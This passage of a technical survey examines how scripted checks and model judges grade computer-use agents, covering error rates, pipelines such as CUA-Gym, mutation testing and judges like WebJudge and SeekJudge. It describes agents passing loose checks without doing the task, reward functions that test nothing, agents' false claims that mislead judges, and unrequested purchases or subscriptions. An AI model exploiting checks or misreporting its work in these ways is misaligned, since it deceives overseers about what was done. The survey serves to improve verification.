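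This is good evidence that the rules make mistakes that a capable model can find. The two-thirds error rate applies only to the 71 runs on which the checkers disagreed, where at least one of them had to be wrong. If the reviewer was right, the rules erred at least 48 times in about 1,000 runs, or just under 5%. The true rate could be higher, because nobody re-examined the roughly 930 runs on which the two checkers agreed, and both may have made the same mistake on some of them. For example, a rule and a judge could both pass a run that saved the right file but deleted another one. Fifty such shared errors would raise the rules' error rate to about 10% without changing the number of disagreements.

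The result also depends on the judge. A careless judge would disagree with the rule more often and be wrong in most of those cases, which would make the same rule look much better. To get an error rate from a study like this, the researchers would also have to review a random sample of the cases where the judge and the rule agreed.

Faulty rules also affect tests of judges. OmniGUIRewardBench takes its reference labels from the rules, so the rules score 100% on it by construction. When a judge correctly contradicts a faulty rule, the benchmark counts the verdict as an error.

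### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* tries to avoid some of these problems by dividing each task into many smaller checks. Most are still scripts, but a language model answers yes-or-no questions about things a script can't judge, such as whether an email suits its context. The developers accept a question only if the model reliably separates labelled correct results from similar-looking incorrect ones. The model's answers make up 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

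Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, argue that some tasks are still graded too coarsely. They work for Scale AI, which builds its own training tasks and graders. In task 010, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys in a mailbox and compile a checklist across ten files. The check compares the result with one reference file and returns 0 or 1, even though tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1. This doesn't prove the check wrong, since a strong model can make a mistake that weaker ones happen to avoid. But a checklist with one wrong entry gets the same 0 as an empty one, so the score doesn't show how much of the task the agent got right.

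Shi and colleagues also criticise task 018, in which the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. They say that a minor formatting difference or a small offset in time reduces the score to zero. The complaint about formatting is persuasive, but the one about time is less so, because people who receive the wrong starting time may miss the meeting.

*OSWorld 2.0* results come in two forms, which *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent that explores new software to improve itself, writes out as follows. For N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N between 0 and 1:

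$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the binary score counts only tasks with full marks. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 on each of ten tasks, while another completes four and scores 0 on the other six. The first agent has a partial score of 60 and a binary score of 0, and the second has 40 on both. The two measures rank the agents in opposite orders, and neither score can be calculated from the other without the results for individual tasks.

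The gap between partial and binary scores widens with the number of checkpoints. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its partial score would be about 95, but it would complete only 25% of the tasks. Errors in the checks compound in the same way. If each checkpoint wrongly rejected 1% of correct work, a perfect agent's partial score would drop by about one point and its binary score by 24. Real checkpoints are not independent, so the actual figures would differ, but a binary score over many checks is still more sensitive to false rejects than a partial score.

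The binary and partial scores are easy to confuse because both are percentages. Epoch AI charts the binary score for *OSWorld 2.0*, whereas Steel.dev ranks agents by the partial score on its leaderboard and warns against comparing it with pass rates on the original *OSWorld*. The set of tasks can also vary. *RSIAgent* reports results for 82 tasks that run offline instead of the full 108, and counts one of them as zero because its set-up failed.

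### Which error is more common

False rejects seem to be the bigger problem in the studies so far, but this is partly because of which runs were reviewed. Gan et al. and Dong et al. reviewed only recorded failures, which cannot include false accepts. *AgentRewardBench* is better evidence because it includes both recorded successes and recorded failures, and it still shows four false rejects for each false accept.

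That ratio depends on the agents as well as on the rules. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs really succeed, which is within the range the experts found for individual agents. With the precision and recall above, the rules reject 44.1% of the successful runs and accept 4.6% of the failed ones. The table shows what happens if these two rates stay the same while the agent gets weaker or stronger.

| Real successes in 1,000 runs | False rejects | False accepts | Share of passed runs that really failed |
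|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 44 | 61% |
| 300 | 132 | 32 | 16% |
| 800 | 353 | 9 | 2% |

If an agent succeeds in fewer than about one run in ten, the same rules produce more false accepts than false rejects because there are so many failures to misjudge. Agents often succeed this rarely at the start of training on hard tasks. In practice, the two error rates would also change with the agent's ability. A stronger agent may find more valid solutions that the rules' author didn't expect, and its failures may look more convincing.

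Exact-match checks tend to reject valid answers, while checks that look for a phrase or a file tend to accept bad results. The low precision on AssistantBench shows that most passes can be false accepts even when the agents are not trying to exploit the checks.

All of these audits concern runs that agents had already produced or faults that a reviewer thought of. Reviewing runs shows how often a check fails on those particular agents' behaviour. Reading the code or trying trivial strategies can reveal faults that no agent has yet exploited, as with the empty replies in *WebArena*, but it doesn't show how often an agent will exploit them. Reviewers can also look for false accepts by deliberately damaging a correct result. When Shi and colleagues did this with 38 office documents, none of their model-written checks rejected the damaged version.

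Such error rates depend on how agents behave, and training changes that behaviour. If an audit of the spreadsheet task included only agents that zoomed out from 260% to 100%, it would find no errors in the check. An agent in training that drags the slider to 10% earns the same reward, so the reward does not steer it back to a readable sheet.

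## Checks written by coding models, and how to test them

One person would need about eleven years to write ten thousand checks by hand, at two hours each. Developers now have coding models write the checks, along with the tasks and the starting states. This produces far more scripts than anyone can read, so they also need automatic ways to find the bad ones.

### One agent builds the solved state, another writes the reward

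CUA-Gym, the dataset by Wang and colleagues, comes from a pipeline of such models. It builds each task in these steps:

1. A model writes an instruction and lists the files, records and application states that the task needs.
2. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, starts two virtual machines.
3. A second agent, the Generator, writes two scripts. One puts the first machine into the starting state, and the other puts the second machine into the solved state.
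4. A third agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward function. It cannot open the Generator's scripts, but it can inspect the state of both machines.
5. The Orchestrator accepts the task if both scripts run without errors, the reward is exactly 1 on the solved state and 0 on the starting state, and the reward function contains none of six forbidden patterns. Otherwise the Discriminator writes a review and the agents try again, for up to five rounds.

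In one recorded case, the task was to add Optimistic and Pessimistic scenarios to a spreadsheet, each with its own five values. The Generator gave both scenarios the pessimistic values. The Discriminator's reward function tested for the values the task required, so it gave the supposedly solved state only 0.65. The review identified the mistake, the Generator corrected it, and the task passed in the second round.

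Wang and colleagues argue that if the same agent built the solved state and wrote the reward function, the function would tend to check how the agent had built that state instead of whether the task was done. For the taxi claim, an agent that had just inserted a database row with the description "Taxi to airport" might write a check that requires exactly this description. The check would correctly distinguish the solved state from the starting state, but it would reject every claim where the employee left the description blank.

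In early prototypes the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts, and it sometimes wrote rewards that tested nothing. One example set a flag to true and then gave points for it:

```
chart_verified = True
if chart_verified:
    score += 0.5
```

One reward function gave 0.3 points if a file called report.xlsx existed, so an empty file would have earned them. The pipeline now scans each reward function for checks like this before accepting it. The scan also rejects functions that return a fixed score or that have a comment such as "assume X is correct" in place of an actual test.

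The separation is incomplete, because the Discriminator can still see "Taxi to airport" on the solved machine and require it. Both agents also work from the same instruction and application guide. If they misread the instruction in the same way, the check is wrong even though all five conditions hold.

Accepted tasks then go through two filters. In the first, language models from different families vote on each task, and a majority must approve it. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task several times, and both the reward function and a separate model judge score each attempt. If the two scores diverge, the task goes back to the Discriminator. Wang and colleagues also remove tasks that the model never solves and keep fewer of those it solves at once. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial runs removed another 1,278, together about 12% of the tasks the agents had accepted.

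### A check that never reads the amounts

One published example shows how much can still get past a check. The agent has to copy 50 expenses in six currencies from a PDF into a spreadsheet and recalculate each dollar amount with a formula. It then has to highlight the rows that are off by more than a cent (there are six) and add a summary sheet and a pie chart.

The reward function counts the rows, the column headings and the formulas of each type. It also tests for exactly six yellow rows, a summary of the six currencies and a pie chart. It doesn't test which six rows are yellow or compare any amount with the PDF. A spreadsheet of 50 invented expenses, with the right kinds of formula and any six rows highlighted, would earn full marks.

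Wang and colleagues present this task as an example of a reward in which no single component is enough, and an agent that skips the chart does lose 0.15. But every component tests the form of the spreadsheet, while the purpose of the task was to find errors in the figures. The five conditions could not reveal this problem because the starting state contains no spreadsheet and the solved state contains a perfect one, so even a very loose check separates them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly loose checks can pass their safeguards.

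### Repairing checks on real applications

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a library of checking functions for each of 33 real desktop applications, instead of a separate script for each task. A library has about 18 functions on average. The functions read the application's state through whichever route is most reliable, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks combines about seven checks. A mistake in a shared function can make the results wrong for every task that uses it, but a single repair fixes them all.

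To find mistakes in the checks, the researchers had a strong agent attempt about 15 fairly easy tasks per application and saved the final state of each machine. The checks scored that state, and a language model separately judged whether each criterion was met. If the results differed and the system attributed the error to the check, it revised the check's code or documentation and reran the check on the same saved state. The system could not change the task, the run or the expected result.

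In one case, an agent had to import three images into darktable, a program for organising and editing photos, then tag them and give them star ratings. The language model judged all ten criteria met, but the checks passed only six. The checks looked for tag names in library.db, while the current version of darktable stores them in data.db, so the database query failed and the script counted the error as a missing tag. Once the check used the right file, all ten criteria passed. A safer script would report a failed query separately from a missing tag.

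Of 450 such runs, 159 produced at least one disagreement. The system attributed 76 of these to faulty checks and repaired 68 within three attempts. These attributions could be wrong, but Wei and colleagues also compared the checks with human verdicts on 120 tasks, and agreement rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% after.

The model judge agreed with the human verdicts on only 95 of the 120 tasks (79%), a lower rate than the checks had before any repair. It could still expose faults in the checks because it made different mistakes. However, a repair counts as finished when the check agrees with the judge, so a wrong judgment can make a correct check wrong. As in the comparison with Codex, mistakes that the check and the judge share also go unnoticed.

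No script could check some of the criteria. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a script can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to check whether it connects the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with such criteria and left them out of the benchmark.

### Simulated sites as training grounds

The next version of darktable may move its tags again, but the developers of a simulated site decide where the evidence is stored and can keep it there. The 94 imitation web applications in CUA-Gym all give scripts the same interface. One call loads a prepared state, and another returns the starting state, the current state and a list of the differences. The list leaves out fields that change when someone only views a page, much as the stricter taxi check does with its ROUTINE list. Each run has its own session, so many runs can use one site at once without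 affecting each other. One site imitates Expensify, a service for expense claims, so an agent could practise the taxi claim there.

The list of differences makes side effects easy to find if the reward function reads all of it. The sample script that Wang and colleagues provide looks up only the expected changes and adds points for each. If the agent also deleted another claim, the deletion would be on the list but would not affect the score.

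Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, used mirrors of five websites, with a frozen clock so that every run starts from an identical state. Their checks read the site's database and its audit log, which records changes to the site, and ignore the agent's account of what it did. In early pilots they tried to score runs from screenshots, but the screenshots proved too ambiguous.

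On a mirror of Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, the agent usually ordered the right logo design but sometimes went on to place an extra order. A check that looks only for the right order would pass such a run. An audit log can also record actions that are not visible in the final state, such as when the agent submitted a duplicate taxi claim and then deleted it.

Grading from the database also prevented Sahu and Pandey from overrating their training method, in which a model judge supplied the corrections. On the mirror of Shopify, the trained agent made the recommended click in 71% of the situations that called for it, up from none before training. But it failed all five attempts at the whole task because the form had other fields to fill in. On the LinkedIn mirror, the trained agent completed 8 of 20 attempts and the untrained one 0 of 15. These samples are small, and the mirrors are not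 public, so outsiders cannot inspect the checks.

Simulated sites are much simpler than the products they imitate. Those in CUA-Gym average about 6,000 lines of code and 15 page routes. The imitation of Slack, a workplace chat service, has no notifications, no indication of who is online and no administrator policies. For the public release, Wang and colleagues removed logos and replaced distinctive brand colours to avoid trademark problems, so the sites look less like the originals. The sites also lack logins and network delays, so an agent may never learn to wait for a slow page or to check whether a submission went through before pressing the button again.

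Real desktop applications avoid this loss of realism, but they were not designed for checking, and an update can move the evidence that a check depends on. For web tasks, where the live site cannot be reset, a simulated site may be the only practical place to train with a scripted reward.

### What training on these tasks achieved

The finished CUA-Gym dataset has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and the other 94 are the simulated sites. Fewer than 15% of the tasks use the sites. Most of the rest involve documents, spreadsheets, presentations, code or system settings.

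Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 on 10,858 of these tasks. They first trained each model to imitate successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning with the generated rewards.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Larger model, OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Smaller model, *WebArena* | 40.8% | 44.5% |
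| Larger model, *WebArena* | 54.0% | 56.0% |

After the imitation stage alone, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly less than before any training, so its gain seems to come from reinforcement learning. In separate runs with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the model did better with more tasks.

The formula in the paper's main text divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does. According to the appendix, however, training only subtracted the mean, because the division amplifies noise when a group's rewards are nearly equal. Omitting the division also preserves the difference between partial and full credit. If seven runs in a group of eight earn nothing, the eighth gets an advantage of 0.44 for a reward of 0.5 and 0.88 for a reward of 1. With the division, it would get 2.65 for either reward.

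The gains are good evidence that model-written checks can be accurate enough to train on, even if some are as loose as the one for the expense spreadsheet. They are weaker evidence about side effects, because OSWorld-Verified also scores final states with scripts. An agent could therefore learn careless habits that neither set of checks detects. The gains on WebArena come from sites outside the training set, but those sites are also simulated, so the gains don't show how well the skills transfer to live websites.

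The researchers ran the largest experiments only once, so it is also unclear how much the gains would vary between runs. Sahu and Pandey estimated that, with the variation they measured on their least stable tasks, a true improvement of 7.7 points would look like a decline in 33 to 44% of single runs. They trained on far less data and used a different measure, so these percentages do not apply directly to CUA-Gym. Still, the improvements of 2.0 and 3.7 points on *WebArena* are small enough that repeating the training would be worthwhile.

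Wang and colleagues also tested whether a wider variety of sites helps, this time by having the model imitate successful runs. With 3,000 runs, training on 80 sites worked modestly better than training on ten. Doubling the runs from the 80 sites to 6,000 helped considerably more. They conclude that more data cannot replace variety, but to support that, they would also have needed to test 6,000 runs from only ten sites.

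### Corrupting a correct answer

A training gain reflects thousands of checks, so it is little evidence of whether any one of them would catch a serious mistake. Shi and colleagues tested this directly. Coding models at Scale AI had generated 603 checks, and every one gave full marks to the reference answer for its task. For 38 office tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the correct document and ran the check again.

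Twenty-five of the 38 checks still gave the corrupted document full marks. The other 13 marked an individual item as wrong but lowered the total score by only 0.4 to 10.7%, so none of them failed the document.

This result comes from a company's blog post about its own tasks, and the post does not include the documents or the checks. Other pipelines may produce better checks. But if these 38 were a random sample of Scale AI's checks, probably fewer than 8% of its checks would fail such a document, since none of the 38 did.

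Software engineers call this method mutation testing. To apply it to the taxi claim, an engineer would prepare a correct final state and damage it in one way at a time:

- change the amount to 43.50 euros;
- leave the claim as a draft;
- add a second claim for the same ride;
- attach last week's restaurant bill.

The stricter taxi check would reject the first three and accept the fourth, so the engineer would know that the script needs to look at the attachment. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't require an agent. Changing one copied amount or moving the yellow highlighting to a different row would have exposed the gaps in the check for CUA-Gym's expense spreadsheet just as quickly.

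Testing a check only on the reference answer can find false rejects but not false accepts, since a script that always returns 1 would pass. Requiring a score of 0 on the starting state, as CUA-Gym does, catches that script. It also catches a fault described by Shi and colleagues, in which a blank template or the unedited original file scores over 80%. Neither test covers the nearly correct results that a capable agent is most likely to produce when it fails. Corruption tests are meant to fill this gap, but they cover only the errors that someone thought to introduce, so a check that passes them may still accept other bad results.

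### Why averages hide serious mistakes

For the 13 checks that registered the wrong number, the scoring rule was the problem. Many rewards are weighted averages:

$$R = \sum_{i} w_i c_i$$

Here cᵢ is 1 if item i passes and 0 if it fails, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the reference answer scores 1, the drop after a corruption equals the total weight of the items that now fail. The most important number in each of those 13 documents therefore carried at most about a ninth of the weight, and in one case only 0.4%.

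Suppose an agent has to prepare a travel expense report, and the reward consists of 20 checks worth 0.05 each. One tests the total to be reimbursed, and the other 19 test details such as headings, date formats and column order. Run A gets only the total wrong. Run B gets the total right but fails three of the formatting checks.

| Run | Total | Other checks passed | Weighted average | With mandatory total |
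|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 19 of 19 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | right | 16 of 19 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

An accountant would prefer B, since a wrong total makes the report useless and a badly formatted date doesn't. But the weighted average gives A the higher reward. If the algorithm compares these two runs, it makes A's actions more likely and B's less likely.

Shi and colleagues recommend a mandatory condition, which they call a hard gate. In its simplest form, it multiplies the average by a number g that is 1 if the essential fact is right and 0 otherwise:

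$$R = g \sum_{i} w_i c_i$$

This reverses the order of the two runs and still gives partial credit for everything else. Giving the total a larger weight would help too, but it would have to outweigh the formatting points that a competing run might lose, which in the example means more than three of the other checks together.

Mandatory conditions also have drawbacks. If all the runs in a group get the total wrong, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them, even if some came much closer than others. A false reject also does more harm. If the script misreads "1.204,50" as a little over one euro, a correct report loses its whole reward instead of a twentieth of it. Mandatory conditions therefore suit facts that are essential to the task and a script can read reliably, such as a stored amount or the status of a claim.

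The reward in *OpenComputer* (Wei and colleagues) is an even simpler average, the share of checks that pass. With about seven checks per task, one failure lowers the reward by about 14 percentage points, whether the check covers the main result or a minor detail. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 88.4% but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. A benchmark can solve much of this problem by reporting both numbers, but a training algorithm that uses only the average needs the distinction between full and partial completion built into the reward.

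### Fuzzing the checker

Someone has to choose how to damage the result in each corruption test. *Fuzzing* automates this by generating many altered results and running the checker on each one. For the taxi claim, a program could try thousands of combinations of amount, date, status, number of claims and PDF contents.

The program also has to identify which verdicts are wrong, which is easy for some alterations. Changing the amount should always lower the score, while a harmless change to the description should leave it the same. If the score doesn't drop when the amount changes, that points to a false accept. If it changes after a harmless edit to the description, that points to a false reject. A person still needs to review alterations with no clear right verdict.

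Researchers have tested fuzzing on checkers outside graphical software. On a desktop, each altered result may involve several files, a database and the settings of an open application, so it takes more work to prepare than a line of text. Simulated websites make this preparation easier, because a script can load an altered state and run the checker without an agent clicking through the task.

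## How models judge a recorded run

A script that checks the taxi claim has to query the right database table. A model judge instead uses what a person replaying the run would see, including the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and sometimes the agent's reasoning, so it can grade work in programs for which nobody has written a check. Its main difficulty is the amount of material, because a run of 100 steps leaves about 100 screenshots and the verdict may depend on a single digit in one of them.

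### Choosing which screenshots to read

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to judge a run from its final screenshot alone. For the taxi claim, that screenshot might show taxi.pdf in the Receipts folder but not the amount. The evaluator for WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, receives more of the run. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), it gets all the screenshots (or the last 30, if there are more) and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. Developers soon used general-purpose models as a source of reward too. Wan and colleagues cite as examples DigiRL, which trained agents to control devices, and WebRL, which trained web agents.

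Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, criticised both ways of choosing screenshots. The final one omits the intermediate steps, while the full set can overload the model or exceed the length of input it accepts. Their own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. From the instruction alone, a model lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy. For the taxi claim, these would be the date, the amount, the submission, and the file's name and folder.
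2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots below a threshold drop out.
3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because Xue and colleagues found that such answers often contain invented claims that mislead the judge. Ignoring the answer is reasonable for a form-filling task but riskier when the user asked for information. Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps on the transit authority's website but never gave it to the user. The run looks successful in the screenshots, so a judge that doesn't read the answer could easily accept it.

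Rating every screenshot also takes a separate model call, so long runs need many calls. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model to do the rating, leaving two calls per run for a larger one. *StructAgent* (2026) uses the same protocol with an open model as the judge, and its verdicts matched human labels on 129 of 150 runs.

### A reward model made from the agent

ByteDance generated training tasks on 690 websites, but the tasks had no checking script or reference answer. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the company scored the runs with the agent's own model, UI-TARS-2, which it had first trained as a judge using annotated data and reinforcement learning.

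This judge reads the full text history but only the last five screenshots, because more would not fit in its input. For earlier screens, it has only the agent's text. Suppose the agent clicks the wrong file in the upload window and writes "attached the taxi receipt". The screenshot from that step would show last week's restaurant bill, but after ten more steps the judge would no longer receive that screenshot and would have only the agent's mistaken account of what was attached.

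On 300 runs with human labels, the judge reached an F1 score of 83.8%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The same F1 can result from many false accepts and few false rejects, or the reverse. The researchers report a relatively high rate of false accepts, but they still found the judge effective for training and saw no substantial signs of reward hacking when they inspected the rewards by hand. They attribute this to the many correct steps a failed run can contain. When the judge wrongly accepts such a run, training reinforces the correct steps along with the wrong ones, and the researchers believe the benefit outweighs the harm.

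This explanation is plausible for an agent that is still learning to navigate a website. If it fills in the whole taxi claim but forgets to press Submit, most of what it did is worth repeating. But the false accept also reinforces stopping at a draft, which matters more once the agent can fill in forms reliably. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* doesn't test the explanation by training a second agent with corrected rewards. The finished agent improved on its benchmarks, for example from 83.7% to 88.2% on the web tasks of Online-Mind2Web. However, ByteDance made it by merging several separately trained models, so the gain is not due to this judge alone.

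### Writing the rubric before reading the run

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, divides the verdict into smaller questions by first writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and then scoring the run against it. Despite its name, it is a judge and not an interactive verifier, because it never interacts with the machine.

The model that writes the rubric reads only the instruction. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Using separate calls for writing and scoring removed that bias, but the rubrics had other faults. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville and look up songs by the performers. The early rubric also asked for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user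 had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, the same work scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

A judge could also deduct points several times for a single mistake. An agent had to find who has the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for the lookup, because it judges each step by the information the agent had at the time.

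Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If the user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the price criterion counts only if such a flight exists. The rubric marks this criterion as conditional, and the verifier decides whether it applies after examining the screenshots.

### Matching evidence to each criterion

The verifier then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. WebJudge gives each screenshot a single rating for the whole task, so it could drop the only screenshot that shows a minor requirement. The verifier keeps separate screenshots for the criterion about which folder the agent saved taxi.pdf in, even if many others show the claim form. If two screenshots are equally relevant, the verifier keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.

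The Universal Verifier also scores the rubric twice, first from the text of the actions and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose a false statement by the agent. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, although the page on its screen showed 2.8%. Unlike WebJudge, the Universal Verifier reads the final answer, but it gives precedence to the screenshots when the two conflict.

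Missing evidence is harder to handle than a contradiction. One agent was asked to name the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the Western Conference but looked at only one of the conference's two divisions. The verifier treats this as a failure, because the agent should have checked the other division. But if an agent looks through a business's whole website, finds no booking page and reports that online booking isn't available, the verifier accepts the conclusion.

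### Separate scores for process and outcome

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i}$$

A is the set of criteria that apply, so a conditional criterion is left out of both sums if its condition is not met. A separate outcome verdict is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an extra purchase.

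Suppose the rubric for the taxi claim gives 2 points for opening a new claim, 3 for entering the right date and amount, 3 for submitting it, and 2 for saving the confirmation if the portal issues one. Four runs might then score as follows:

| Run | Points | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does everything correctly | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | success |
| The portal breaks down at submission and the agent reports it | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | failure |
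| The agent enters 45.80 euros and completes the rest | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | failure |
| The claim is correct, but the agent also signs the user up for a paid service | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | failure |

In the second run, the breakdown was outside the agent's control, so the agent gets full credit for trying to submit, and the confirmation criterion no longer applies. Rosset and colleagues treat login walls, out-of-stock products and CAPTCHAs the same way, as long as the agent clearly reports the problem. They deduct points for avoidable failures, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt.

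The verifier makes a separate pass over the run to look for side effects, because a rubric written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user asked for a comparison of shipping costs for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. The verifier adds a criterion for each side effect it finds, weighted by its severity. In the table, the unwanted subscription adds 2 possible points, and the agent earns neither.

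Neither score is enough as a reward alone. The outcome verdict treats the second and third runs alike, although only the third contains a mistake that training should discourage. The process score gives the run with the paid subscription 0.83 despite that mistake, a weakness it shares with weighted averages of scripted checks. Multiplying the two scores would fix the second problem, but it would also give the blocked run 0. Rosset and colleagues measured how well the scores match human labels but did not train an agent with the scores, so the best way to combine the two is an open question.

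A developer using this judge with GRPO would also benefit from writing the rubric once per task. Rosset and colleagues found that agreement with human labels varied noticeably between repetitions with identical prompts, which they attribute to randomness in how the rubrics are written. If each of eight runs had its own rubric, some of the differences in reward would come from the rubrics rather than the agent's work. The runs can easily share a rubric because it depends only on the instruction. Sharing saves little money, though, because most of the model calls rate screenshots. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, so a group of eight would still need about 500.

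### Asking about one screenshot at a time

Even if a judge selects the right screenshots, it may misread them when it has to process many at once. Wan and colleagues tested this with 123 runs that could each be judged from one screenshot. They gave the judge that screenshot and added others from the same run. The judge's F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Its recall rose slightly while its precision dropped from 56% to 45%, so the extra screenshots mainly led it to accept more failed runs.

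F1 did not fall when the researchers instead added meaningless images of the same size, so the longer input was not the cause, at least for this judge. The judge was CUAJudge, an earlier design, running on a small open model with eight billion parameters. A larger model might perform better. The test also excluded runs that require comparing several screenshots, where leaving some out would make the judgment worse.

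SeekJudge, the judge that Wan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by turning the run into text first. It uses a single model in four roles:

- **Ground** looks at the screenshot before each action and identifies what the agent clicked. A click at position (128, 453) becomes a click on the Submit button.
- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines.
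- **Seek** reads the resulting timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks a screenshot and asks a question about it, such as "What amount does the claim show?"
- **Analyze** answers that question from the one screenshot.

Seek and Analyze can repeat this for up to eight rounds before Seek scores the run. In a test with two large models sharing the roles, the timeline alone gave an F1 of 72.6% on whole runs, and the questions raised it to 74.9%. The questions helped more in finding individual wrong steps, where F1 rose from 38.7% to 45.7%. Much of the accuracy on whole runs seems to come from the timeline, which is also a weak point. If Condense describes a screen as "claim form filled in" and omits the wrong date, Seek is unlikely to generate a question about it.

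The design suits long runs because no request contains more than two images. For a run with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest request was about 12,000 tokens (the units of text and image data a model processes), compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge. Ground and Condense can also work while the agent is still acting, which cut the time added to each round of training from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

Seek gives each run seven scores, including how much of the task is complete and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small statistical model combines them into one number. For reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues fitted that model to about 1,000 runs labelled by *OSWorld*'s scripts, so the judge still relied on scripts for calibration. A version fitted to other labelled runs also produced a better agent than the scripted reward did, in the one setting where they tested it.

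### Judging from video

*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExeVRM, a model that judges a run from the instruction and a video with one frame per action, taking in up to 100 screenshots at once. The model doesn't read the agent's reasoning or its list of actions, so it can judge any agent and can't be misled by what the agent wrote.

Long videos use too much memory at full resolution, so the method discards parts of the image before the model reads them. It removes large uniform areas, such as an empty background, and any patch that is almost identical to the last version it kept. If only the amount field changes between two frames, the method drops most of the second frame but keeps the new amount. This made it practical to train at 720p instead of 360p, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.7%.

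Training also required failed runs, which are rare in public collections of demonstrations. Song and colleagues made some by pairing a successful run with a different instruction. A model looked at part of the recording and wrote a task that was plausible in the same program but that the recording did not fulfil. For example, a video of someone filing a taxi claim might become a failed attempt to file a hotel claim.

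ExeVRM's overall accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro, the best commercial model tested, and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. But its advantage comes from the groups whose failure examples were made with such mismatched instructions. On runs of agents attempting *OSWorld* tasks, it scored 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2 and below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%. These runs are more like the ones a judge would score in training, although they cover only ten tasks and their labels come from scripts.

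Song and colleagues also compared ExeVRM with methods that use only the first or last screenshot, and ExeVRM did far better. However, they had trained ExeVRM on data from the same collection as the test, while the other methods used the same base model without that training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using video. The main experiments also did not train an agent with ExeVRM, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it works as a reward.

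### Rewards for steps and milestones

SeekJudge also labels each step, and Wan and colleagues add the average of these step scores to the reward for the run:

$$R_i = S_i + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} s_{i,k}$$

Sᵢ is the score for run i as a whole, Nᵢ is its number of steps and sᵢ,ₖ is the score for step k. Two runs that complete the taxi claim can now earn different rewards if one opened several wrong menus. GRPO still gives every step of a run the same advantage.

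On presentation tasks, an agent trained with this reward succeeded in 38.8% of tests, compared with 33.6% when the reward was Sᵢ alone. Training with a plain pass or fail from the same judge gave 35.9%, only about 3 points below the full reward. Success rates varied by about 2 points (one standard deviation) between repeated runs, so that 3-point difference could be partly chance.

Wan and colleagues gave each step its own advantage, which should in principle distinguish useful actions from opening the wrong menus. Across six combinations of model and application, the change in success ranged from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 10.3, with no consistent benefit. A judge's step labels may be too unreliable for assigning credit this precisely, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

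In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) reward fewer steps and choose them from successful runs. When an agent completes a task, a language model extracts a list of milestones from the run. For the taxi claim, these could be "new claim opened", "amount entered", "claim submitted" and "confirmation saved". If the agent finds a better route in a later run, the model updates the list.

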